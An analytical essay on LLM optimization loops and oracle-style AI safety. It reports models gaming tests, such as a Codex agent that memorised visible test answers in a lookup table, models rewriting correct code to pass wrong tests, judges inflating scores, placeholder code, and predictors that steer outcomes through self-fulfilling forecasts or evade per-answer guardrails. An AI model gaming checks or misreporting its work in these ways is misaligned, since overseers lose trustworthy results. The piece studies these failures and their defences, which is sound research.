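| 3 | 1 | No statistically significant gap |

Three people rated each essay using the same instructions as the judge, and nobody saw more than one version of it. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores stalled and dropped in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving in both sets of scores. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds.

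This is reward hacking without any change to the model's weights. Unlike FunSearch, the software did not use scores to decide which drafts to keep, and each new essay replaced the last even if it was worse. The score and the advice affected only what the author wrote next. An imperfect judge can therefore steer a loop through text alone, if the model responds to feedback.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies share blind spots, so the author drifts towards essays that the judge scores too highly. This is probably not the whole explanation. As a control, they gave the essays to a third copy of the model, which had the same instructions but had not seen the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had exploited a shared blind spot, this copy should have overrated them too. Some of the inflation probably came from the judge's exposure to the conversation,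 perhaps because it was biased towards drafts that followed its advice.

That account is also incomplete, because the gap disappeared when the judge saw three rounds and the author only one. With 23 essays in each setting, the experiment could also have missed a modest gap. Still, the control suggests that having a fresh copy of the judge score each result without the history would be an easy precaution.

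Improving the score can also worsen something that nobody measures. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by another group in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic.

### Newer models and false test results

More recent models still change good work to satisfy bad feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems in which some of the visible tests were wrong. After each attempt, the software showed the model one test that its program had failed. In one example, the first program passed both correct visible tests and all 16 hidden ones, but failed the two incorrect tests. The software showed the model one of these incorrect tests, and the model rewrote its program to pass it. The new version failed most of the hidden tests.

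Both commercial models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did this. Some wrote the wrong answer for a particular input directly into the program, and others broke a rule stated in the problem. It is debatable whether this is always reward hacking, because a programmer who trusted the tests might make the same change in good faith. But the models had access to the problem statement throughout and could have resubmitted the program unchanged.

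Chen and colleagues trained models on conversations that contained false test results, which made the models better at keeping a correct program but did not eliminate the problem. This kind of training would help less in a search like AlphaEvolve's, where the database determines which programs survive. If two of the four tests are wrong, a correct program scores two out of four, and a program that also satisfies one of the wrong tests scores three. The software will favour the second program, and a single unlucky edit among thousands is enough to produce it, even if the model never abandons a correct solution on purpose.

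## Coding agents restarted until the tests pass

AlphaEvolve and systems like it mostly search for programs that an evaluator can score exactly. Since 2025, programmers have used similar loops to write whole applications, where each bounded step is a complete coding agent session.

The loop inside a coding agent ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, usually to report that the work is finished. A person used to read that report and decide what to do next. Now the report often goes to an outer loop that may start the agent again. Ronacher describes this as keeping the task alive after the model would have declared it done.

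The inner loop keeps its history in the model's context window and loses it when the session ends. The outer loop keeps what the agent has written to disk, mainly in a repository, which is a folder of code with a record of every saved change. Osmani considers this external memory essential to every long-running agent, because the model retains nothing between runs.

### The Ralph loop

The best-known outer loop fits on one line. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named it after a hapless boy in *The Simpsons* and gives it as a command for a Unix computer:

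`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

Its parts work as follows:

- **while :** repeats everything up to "done" for as long as the command ":" succeeds. That command does nothing and always succeeds.
- **cat PROMPT.md** prints the contents of a file of instructions.
- **|** passes the printed text to the next command.
- **claude-code** starts a new session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with that text as its prompt.
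- **done** marks the end of the repeated part, so the computer goes back to the start.

The line has no stopping rule and doesn't check the result. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates Huntley's post to July 2025. At the time, he was using the loop to build a programming language called CURSED.

Every session gets the same instructions. The agent reads the language's specifications and a to-do list, picks the most important item, checks that nobody has already written it, writes it and runs the tests for that part. If they pass, it updates the list and saves its work. Huntley insists on one item per session because the model has only about 170,000 tokens of usable context, and its work gets worse as the context fills. The next session starts with an empty context and reads the files again. This wastes tokens, but it keeps each session short and focused.

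This script would be the runner in the 100-bit example that carries results over without checking the score. Any selection has to happen inside the session, where the prompt tells the agent to save its work only when the tests pass. Huntley calls the tests "backpressure" and adds that anything that rejects bad code can serve the same purpose, including compilers, type checkers and security scanners.

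An agent that runs the tests can also change them. Huntley asks each session to write down why a test matters, because later sessions won't have that reasoning in their context and will have to decide whether to repair, modify or delete the test.

He also found that Claude tended to write placeholder code that compiled but did very little. He blames training that rewarded code for compiling. His prompt tells Claude in capital letters not to write placeholders. When that fails, he runs more sessions to find them and add them to the list.

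The loop is simple but needs a lot of attention. Huntley watches the output for bad habits, adjusts the prompt, and often throws away the to-do list and has the agent write a new one. Some mornings the code no longer compiles, and he has to either go back to an earlier version or write new prompts to fix it. A month into the project, he noticed that his specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, which had wasted a lot of the agent's work. He expects the method to get a new project about 90% finished, would not use it on existing code, and says it does not work without an experienced engineer.

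Other programmers soon added stopping rules. In *Getting Started With Ralph*, Pocock recommends a script that stops after a maximum number of runs, or earlier if the agent prints an agreed phrase to show that the work is complete. The early stop depends on the agent's judgement of its own work.

### Keeping only improvements

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) adds the comparison that Huntley's script lacks. Andrej Karpathy gave an agent the task of improving the training of a small language model. The agent may edit only the file that defines the model and how it learns. Karpathy instructed it not to change a second file, which contains the data preparation and the evaluation.

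programmerraja, in *Autoresearch*, breaks down the cycle, which in outline is:

1. The agent thinks of a change, such as giving the model more layers, and edits the file.
2. It saves the edit and trains the model for five minutes.
3. It reads the score, which is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of a test text. Lower is better.
4. If the score has improved, it keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

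The agent runs the whole series of experiments itself by following written instructions, with no separate script. Each experiment has a time limit, but the series does not. According to Verdent, a software vendor, the agent's instructions are never to stop and not to ask whether to continue, since the human might be asleep.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports a run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Fewer than 3% of the edits were worth keeping, which doesn't matter much when a failed edit takes five minutes and leaves the code unchanged. Selecting the best of 700 results on the same test text could easily favour lucky scores. But when Karpathy applied the 20 changes to a larger model, it trained 11% faster, so at least some of the gains were real.

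Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that also tune models through repeated experiments. He replied that those methods were far weaker because they lacked a language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier attempts. The agent was working on a model much smaller and simpler than its own, so it was not improving itself. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to do the same on a large scale, with groups of agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas on to bigger ones. He thinks the method will work for any measure that can be evaluated reasonably efficiently.

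### From home-made scripts to standard features

By June 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, was saying that he no longer prompted Claude himself and that his job was "to write loops." Osmani, who quotes him, notes that a year earlier anyone who wanted such a loop had to write and maintain their own scripts. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now have the main parts of a loop built in, such as scheduled, repeating prompts and a goal command that keeps the agent working until a condition is met.

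Osmani recommends having a second agent check the first one's work, because models grade their own work too generously. Claude Code's goal command uses a separate model as its evaluator, but Osmani warns that this is no substitute for the second agent's check, because the evaluator reads only the session transcript and does not judge the quality of the work.

He asked an agent to study competing products and prepare changes that would fill the gaps in his own. He read the research but almost published the changes without examining them properly. When he did, he found they would have made the product considerably more complicated for little benefit.

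### A C compiler from 2,000 sessions

In February 2026, Anthropic published a much larger experiment. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes using a version of the Ralph loop to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. He wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, which is written mostly in C.

Carlini ran 16 copies of the loop at once, each in a separate container with its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file, and the loop started a new session in a fresh container. No agent was in charge of the others. The loop had no stopping rule, although one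 agent accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that killed the script.

| | Whole run | Average per session |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 in two weeks | |
| Tokens read | 2 billion | 1 million |
| Tokens written | 140 million | 70,000 |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | $10 |
| Lines in the finished compiler | 100,000 | 50 |

The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. Their compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, and it can also build large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

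Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback. He writes that the task verifier has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. He kept the printed output short so that it wouldn't fill the context window. Because Claude has no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, he added a quick mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent had its own fixed sample, so it could tell whether it had broken something, and the samples together covered all the tests.

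The first serious obstacle was compiling the kernel. When there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could work on a different one, but the kernel was a single huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the selected files, and the agent could narrow it down by handing some of them back to GCC. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files. More running time alone would not have solved the problem, because the agents kept repeating the same work until a person changed the test.

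Later, new features began to break old ones. Carlini added stricter checks to stop this, but it remained a problem to the end. Several other limits also held:

- The agents could not write a small enough generator for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Its output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step.
- The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable.
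- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. He had given earlier models the same task. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and the versions before it could barely produce a working compiler. So how far the project could get depended on what the model could do in each bounded run as well as on the number of runs.

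### Visible tests and held-out tests

Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products for a living, was uneasy about the result. He writes that passing tests rarely mean the job is done, though it is easy to assume they do. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how wrong that assumption can be.

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code and a set of visible tests. A second, held-out set of tests stays hidden until the end. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while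 a held-out test would require all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the reward hacking gap:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The study used three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Each agent ran inside three outer loops.

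| Outer loop | How it searches | Version it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Ralph) | Each session improves the previous version | The last one |
| Autoresearch | The same single chain | The one with the best visible score |
| AIDE | A tree of versions, with new branches from the most promising one | The one with the best visible score |

Visible scores were close to the maximum for almost every combination of agent and loop, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between the two scores was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three loops. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. No loop was best for every agent, including AIDE, which three of the four researchers had helped to develop. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of loop matters less than the model's ability.

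The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's length, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks of less than 10,000 lines. Among those of more than 25,000, it was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. Length is only a rough guide (R² = 0.21), since some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

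### How selection made a compiler worse

An outer loop can throw away good work, as happened in one run where Codex was the agent, AIDE was the loop, and the task was to write a C compiler. In one version, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In another, it ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored their correct outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. This version identified which test it had been given and returned the stored answer, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected it over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

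A person who compared the two programs would have seen the problem immediately, but AIDE compared only their scores. The problem is partly due to the agent, since the model had to produce the table, but it only had to do so once.

Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap from step to step and found that it never disappeared as the search continued, and that the worst cases often grew worse. The typical gap also rose late in the search with the Linear loop and AIDE, while with Autoresearch it stayed flatter but above zero. Once a program passes nearly all the visible tests, those tests give almost no reason to prefer one version to another. Whatever the tests leave out can then change freely, like the 40 unscored bits in the earlier example.

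The team had seen a stronger version of this effect in an earlier study, included as an appendix. Agents had up to 100 steps to speed up routines for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the routine by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these failures may not have involved gaming the visible score, because a routine can become faster without noticeably speeding up training.

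They also asked the model to review its own history for signs that it was exploiting the test, but this did not reliably help. Without reviews, 78.5% of the optimizations improved the visible score but not the hidden one. Reviewing after every significant improvement cut this to 59.1%. On a second set of problems, taken from programming contests, the same kind of review raised the figure from 44.1% to 64.8%.

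### Gaming or unfinished work

Calling the whole gap reward hacking is questionable. The formula gives the same result for a program that memorizes answers and for a genuine attempt with faults that the visible tests happen to miss. Zhao and colleagues examined the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together, or from unusual cases the program did not handle. One database, whose code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table, passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that the agent was not deliberately cheating in that case.

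Gaps this large must come from faults that appear only when features interact, which the visible tests never check. Bugs scattered at random would produce smaller gaps. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 97% of the time and a held-out test combines four features. If the errors are independent, the program passes 0.97^4, or 89%, of the held-out tests, a gap of about eight points. A test would have to combine more than 20 features to bring the pass rate down to 50%.

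The agent might leave those faults because it stops once the visible tests pass, even though it could make the features work together. Or the task might be too hard for it, in which case better tests wouldn't help. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which fits the first explanation, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points because the agent struggled to satisfy more demands on closely connected code. On several other tasks the gap barely changed.

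Two other facts suggest that a good part of the gap is unfinished work. First, stronger models had smaller gaps. If the gap measured deliberate gaming, it might well have grown as models got better at finding exploits. However, this trend ranks models by their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam that is a weak measure of programming ability. Second, each session was limited to ten minutes, or twenty for compilers, and a tree search typically ended after two to four hours, which is probably too little time to write a complete operating system kernel.

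The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the program, whatever the reason, and "reward hacking" is too strong a term for most of that. The researchers do have some grounds for using it, because the specification said that people would use the features in combination, and a conscientious programmer would have tested some combinations without being asked. A small gap doesn't prove quality, since a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero. The models date from early 2026 or before, and more capable ones will probably have smaller gaps.

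Zhao and colleagues ran Carlini's compiler through their C compiler task. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Agents running under AIDE had a median gap of 55 points on the same task, though with a tiny fraction of the budget. Zhao and colleagues say the compiler is 186,000 lines long, while Carlini says 100,000, possibly because Claude kept adding to it after he published. They also say it was written under continuous human supervision, while Carlini says the agents worked without active human intervention. He did keep improving the tests, so the amount of human involvement was somewhere between the two descriptions.

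The 83.3% pass rate overstates how well the compiler handled unfamiliar tests, because half of the 299 held-out tests came from GCC's "torture" suite, which the compiler's developers had already used as a target. If it passed all 150 of those, as Zhao and colleagues' description implies, it passed about two-thirds of the remaining 149. In nearly all its failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so nothing had pushed the agents to detect errors. After two weeks of automated work, most of the error detection that a compiler needs was still missing, though the agents had not cheated by any reasonable definition.

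### Protecting the score

Several practitioners try to stop the agent from editing the tests its code must pass. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* advises programmers to have Claude write a test that reproduces a bug, save the test, and block edits to it while Claude fixes the bug. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, sorts a project's files into three groups. The loop may change ordinary code freely, may only propose changes to some other files for a person to accept or reject, and may not change the files that define the score. It may add new checks but not weaken old ones, and it may not change part of the product and the measure of that part in the same round.

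These rules would not have stopped the lookup table, because Codex memorized the tests' answers without changing the tests. Hidden or freshly generated tests would have exposed it, but they would have to be kept out of the search. If the loop used their scores to choose between versions, it would start to select programs that suited those tests as well.

Kenny also points out that tests protect only what a team already knows. A screen can look complete but save nothing, and more runs produce such failures faster and more cheaply. He therefore uses tests to preserve what works, and looks for the next improvement by sending the product a real user's request and examining what happens.

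### Where loops work well

Ronacher is sceptical of loops but finds that they already do some jobs astonishingly well. One is porting a program to another programming language, which he has done himself with MiniJinja, a template engine. Others are performance experiments, scanning for security holes, and research that produces findings but no code for a product. In most of these cases the loop either transforms existing code or produces something that nobody intends to keep for long.

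Porting also lets the runner generate as many new tests as needed, because the old program gives the right answer for any input. Memorizing a fixed set of tests would therefore not help. SpecBench's agents lacked this advantage. GCC served the same purpose as the old program when Carlini's agents were compiling the kernel. Performance experiments can be measured similarly directly, provided that the program's results are also checked.

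Ronacher has had much less success with code that has to last. Models tend to respond to each failure with a local defence, such as an extra check or a fallback, whereas the right repair in a well-designed system is often to make the faulty state impossible. These defences accumulate as the loop runs, and the program gradually becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust. A test suite would rarely catch this, since each defence makes some test pass. In June 2026, he thought hands-off tools were producing worse code than he had been getting the previous autumn, because the agent now worked for half an hour or more without a person stepping in.

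Huntley, by contrast, argues that more loops with different prompts can fix any problem AI creates. That could be true of individual faults, but fixing them this way makes the program's owners dependent on the loop. Ronacher worries about what happens to such a program if its owners lose access to the models or can no longer afford them. Osmani uses loops every day but expects his product would deteriorate if he relied on them entirely and stopped reviewing the code. He recommends them for tasks with a clear end point and advises against them for work that depends on taste, such as making a design "good".

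### After the last test passes

Huntley's one-line script keeps calling the agent even after the program passes every test and its score can't improve. Programmers call the result overbaking. HumanLayer's history mentions a loop that ran too long and added support for post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers.

Huntley's prompts make this kind of growth easy. When the to-do list runs out, he has the agent compare the code with the specifications and write a new list. The prompt also allows the agent to write specifications for missing parts of the language's standard library and to correct specifications that contradict each other. The specifications, which describe the finished product, are therefore part of the state carried from one session to the next, and each session can add to them.

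Huntley's later plans, described in *everything is a ralph loop*, are for autonomous loops that develop products and optimize them for revenue, which, unlike a test suite's score, has no upper limit.

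## Question-answering systems consulted again and again

A firm's managers can optimize its revenue without a script by asking an AI each morning what to do, having their employees do it, and asking again the next day. The runner is then an institution, and the AI only answers questions. Researchers have proposed question-answering AI as a safer alternative to agents, and have argued for more than a decade about how much of the danger returns when people act on the answers.

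### Tools, oracles and the Scientist AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility", or measure of success, that it seeks to maximize.

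Google Maps is reassuring partly because it does so little. A tool that could plan for a whole company would propose options that its users had never considered and couldn't easily check. The difference between a tool and an agent is also small, since a program that displays the best route and a program that drives along it can use the same search. Companies have good commercial reasons to turn tools into agents. For example, an autopilot would be useless if it waited for a person to approve every adjustment.

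In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in 2012, and in 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI, which they describe as similar. The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, with more weight on those that are short and fit well. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. If two equally good theories put the chance that a drug is harmful at 0% and 80%, the inference machine should return 40%.

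In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose limiting two of the three ingredients of agency, a system's available actions and its goal-directedness, while pursuing the third, intelligence. The 2025 paper argues that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. But a firm that consults such a system can restore both the actions and the goal-directedness, because it has employees who can act and a goal of its own.

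### A firm that asks every morning

Suppose a firm makes lamps for $10 each and sells 200 − 4p of them a day at a price of p dollars. Its daily profit is

(p − 10) × (200 − 4p)

which is highest at $30. The firm starts at $20 and changes its price by at most a dollar a day. Each morning, the managers send an oracle the current price and costs, and ask which would bring the most profit: raising the price by a dollar, lowering it by a dollar or leaving it alone. The oracle knows how demand depends on price, always gives the correct answer and remembers nothing from one morning to the next.

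After ten mornings the price settles at $30, and the daily profit has risen from $1,200 to $1,600. If the cost of a lamp rises to $16, the best price becomes $33, and the firm reaches it in three more mornings. So the firm and the oracle together fit the working definition of an optimizer, although the oracle has no goal and no memory.

The firm supplies everything except the answers:

- The **carried state** is the price, which is in force in the world and appears in the next question.
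- The **selection signal** is the word "profit". If the managers asked which price would sell the most lamps, the same oracle would lead them to cut the price every day.
- The **runner** is the managers, who also decide when to stop asking.

Small changes in how the managers behave have very different effects:

| What the managers do | What happens to the price |
|---|---|
| Follow every answer and report the new price | Reaches $30 after 10 mornings and stays there |
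| Follow every answer but send the first day's question each time | Passes $30 and reaches $50, where nobody buys, after 30 mornings |
| Follow the answer on a random half of mornings and otherwise do nothing | Reaches $30 after 20 mornings on average |
| Follow the answer 60% of the time and otherwise do the opposite | First reaches $30 after 50 mornings on average |
| Refuse to go above $25 | Stops at $25 after 5 mornings |

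The second row shows that without the reports, the oracle gives a correct answer to an outdated question, and the price keeps rising. The next two rows show that ignoring advice at random only slows the firm down. Even managers who do the opposite of what the oracle advises 40% of the time reach the same price eventually, because their mistakes don't favour any particular price. A consistent refusal works much better. It costs the firm $100 a day in profit, and its effect doesn't weaken as the mornings add up.

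Managers who distrust advice could ask only for facts. At $20, they might ask how many lamps they would sell at $19, $20 and $21. The answers are 124, 120 and 116. The managers multiply these by margins of $9, $10 and $11 to get profits of $1,116, $1,200 and $1,276, so they raise the price. Repeating this takes them to $30 on the same day as before. The managers now compare the options instead of the oracle doing so, but the loop still optimizes.

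Limiting the system to questions about specific options does make one difference, because the managers have to think of the options themselves. The open question "Which action would most raise our profit?" removes that limit, and a truthful answer could be to mislead a regulator or to buy up a competitor's supplier. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking their system for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, such as gaining money or influence, which help achieve other goals. They write that this could happen even though nothing rewards the system, because looking for the plan most likely to succeed resembles maximizing a reward. The plan can contain instrumental goals even when the system that wrote it has none.

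The wording of the question also determines how far ahead the system plans. Skipping maintenance raises today's profit, so a firm that asks each morning only how to maximize that day's profit will skip it every day. If the firm asks about profit over the next ten years instead, the system gives it the first step of a ten-year plan each morning and corrects the plan after each report, as in receding-horizon control.

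### Forecasts that make themselves true

So far the oracle's answers have affected the world only through what they recommend, but a forecast can also change the thing it predicts. Section 3.7 of the 2025 paper, which covers how agency could emerge, begins with this problem. Bengio and colleagues accept a point they attribute to Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), that even an oracle can count as an agent because its answers inform people who act.

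Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 10%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it publishes 99%, depositors rush to withdraw and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Both forecasts are correct once they are public, so an oracle required only to be accurate could publish either.

Rewarding the AI for accuracy measured afterwards would be a bad way to choose between the two forecasts. The average squared error of a correct forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for the first forecast and 0.0099 for the second. An AI that learned from its later errors would therefore do better by causing the bank run, because a bank that almost always fails is easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that a system that maximizes its long-run accuracy might find ways to make the world more predictable.

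LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the Scientist AI, took up the problem in its technical paper of 2026. There Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a consistent forecast as

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Q is the trained predictor, y is the event and x is the background information. The "do" means that the predictor accounts for the effects of publishing q. The bank question has two solutions, and some questions have none. Suppose a traffic jam has an 80% chance of forming if the published forecast is 50% or lower, and a 10% chance if the forecast is higher, because drivers then stay at home. No forecast is right, so the software around the predictor can publish 50%, which misses by the least.

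This software, called the scaffold, also chooses among the solutions when there are several. In the 2026 paper, it must choose by explicit rules that people have audited, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. That rule would select the 10% forecast for the bank.

Repeated forecasts can steer an outcome much further than a single forecast can. In another of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and a predictor publishes the probability that it will go up. Publishing any probability between 25% and 75% makes it the true probability. A predictor that published 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above could bring the number from 0 to 10 in 20 steps on average and hold it nearby. Every forecast would be correct, so checking the forecasts' accuracy would not reveal the steering.

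LawZero's answer is a condition called consequence-invariance. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely given the past and differ only in a relabelling, such as swapping up and down, the predictor must treat them alike. Here, its forecasts at any position and at the mirror position must add up to 100%. The steering predictor publishes 75% at both 3 and −3, which makes 150%, so the condition rules it out. But a predictor that pulls the number back to 0 publishes 25% at 3 and 75% at −3, which is allowed. The condition protects against steering only to the extent that the situation has such symmetries, and real markets and elections have few obvious ones.

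The condition also applies only to the predictor. If a firm would profit from the number being 10, its own software could pick the most profitable of the consistent forecasts at every step. The firm would then be steering the number even though the predictor had no preference, so the paper requires audited rules for choosing among the forecasts.

### Safeguards over many questions

The 2025 paper offers several safeguards against agency arising inside the system. They fare differently when a firm asks every morning and reports back:

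| Safeguard | What it is meant to prevent | Effect of daily questions and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a fixed set of data | Rewards for changing the world | None, as long as the firm doesn't retrain the system on its results |
| Keep no memory between questions | Goals that persist | The firm's reports carry the information instead |
| Allow only one correct probability per question | Freedom to choose an answer for its effects | None, if the question is consistent |
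| Favour short theories | Hidden goals inside a theory | None, but the firm's goal is in the question |
| Ask what would happen if nobody read the answer | Self-fulfilling forecasts | Applies to one answer at a time |

The fourth safeguard depends on a penalty for longer theories. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions make the theory 1,024 times less likely before any data are considered. This penalty doesn't apply when the firm writes its goal into the question.

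To keep the system non-agentic, Bengio and colleagues advise against feeding its outputs and new observations into the next question the way the firm's reports do. They also propose using a second copy of the system to judge whether releasing an answer might cause harm.

The last safeguard in the table is a counterfactual oracle, which estimates what would happen if, for example, someone deleted its answer at once. For the bank, this question has only one correct answer, which is the chance that the bank fails when no forecast appears. The paper again cites Armstrong and O'Rorke for this approach.

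A daily loop makes this hypothetical harder to state. By the hundredth morning, the firm's prices, contracts and staff all reflect earlier answers. A question that assumes the AI has never influenced the firm would contradict the reports that come with it. Contradictory conditions leave the probability undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Any answer would then count as correct, which the third safeguard was supposed to prevent. The managers can still assume that nobody will read today's answer, but that deals only with today's forecast, not with the changes caused by the previous 99.

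Episodic training for an oracle has a similar limit. It scores each answer separately and ignores what happens afterwards, so it doesn't reward a slightly worse answer today that makes tomorrow's question easier, just as MONA's one-step training doesn't reward hacks that take several steps. But the firm can still link the episodes through its reports.

A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers, which leaves little room for a hidden message or a persuasive argument. The lamp firm's oracle has three possible answers, so each carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Over 250 mornings the total is 396 bits, nearly four times the 100 bits needed to specify the target string in the earlier example. The firm needed only ten of these answers to find its best price. A short list therefore limits the answers' total influence only if someone also limits the number of questions.

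### Many acceptable answers

The second copy that checks answers, called a guardrail, has become a central part of LawZero's design. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Bengio also suggested using such predictors to monitor untrusted AI agents and reject potentially dangerous inputs or outputs.

For each answer, the guardrail estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a limit α, the scaffold withholds the answer.

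This check looks at one answer at a time. Suppose the harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 to begin with, α is 0.1, and every answer raises the log-odds by 0.05. Every answer passes. If the increases simply add up, this happens:

| Answers released | Total increase in log-odds | Probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0105% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.5% |
| 250 | 12.5 | 96% |

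The numbers are invented, and the effects of real answers could overlap or cancel out. But Bengio and colleagues note that many acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect. Their safety theorem therefore uses a separate limit for the whole period of use, and they say that a developer must show how it relates to the limit on each answer. One solution is a risk budget. If the total allowance is 1 and there are 250 answers, each answer could use 0.004. This is a form of fuel, with risk as the metered resource, and it requires someone to fix the number of answers in advance or keep a running total. Bengio and colleagues leave running totals and resets between episodes to future work.

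The theorem addresses a different danger, that training might by chance produce a predictor whose errors work together to cause harm. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) uses the board game Go to explain why he considers this unlikely. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, a player choosing at random has a 1 in 10^200 chance of making a good enough move every time. A predictor that pursued a hidden, difficult goal would need a similar series of well-aimed errors, and training does not favor such errors.

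That argument is reasonable if errors are roughly independent, though a single systematic bias could produce many related errors at once. It doesn't apply to the firm. Someone who asks an honest oracle for the move most likely to win, and plays it every turn, will make 100 good moves in a row without any luck. The loop doesn't need coordinated errors, because every question is aimed at the same goal.

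### Can people choose not to build the agent?

When Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of the 2025 paper to the discussion forum LessWrong, the comments were mostly about how easily people might accidentally turn the system into an agent.

The commenter Raymond D thought the paper drew too sharp a line. The paper counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. But he argued that one could train a program merely to classify moves by quality, and it would become a player as soon as someone labelled its outputs "moves". In his view, people can easily turn an oracle into some kind of agent by accident, because this happens as soon as its outputs affect the world in any consistent way, even without feedback. He agreed that people could choose to build agents but doubted that they could easily avoid building them.

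Matt MacDermott, one of the paper's authors, replied with his own views. He placed AI systems on a spectrum. At one end is a system that takes several actions a second and learns from a company's share price over many years, which would almost certainly be a powerful agent if it were competent. Language models that learn from the results of shorter tasks are well below it. At the other end are systems whose training depends only on their outputs, not on what those outputs cause. Someone might turn one of these into an agent with a little scaffolding, but he thought it was an important difference that people could choose not to.

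Another commenter made a stronger claim, that an oracle is an agent if anyone acts on its advice at all. MacDermott's reply, the best argument in the exchange, was that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to bring about an outcome even when people try to prevent it, so the outputs have to change with people's plans. An oracle's answers, he said, depend on what is true, whatever its users intend to do with them. He set aside self-fulfilling forecasts, where the answer affects what is true.

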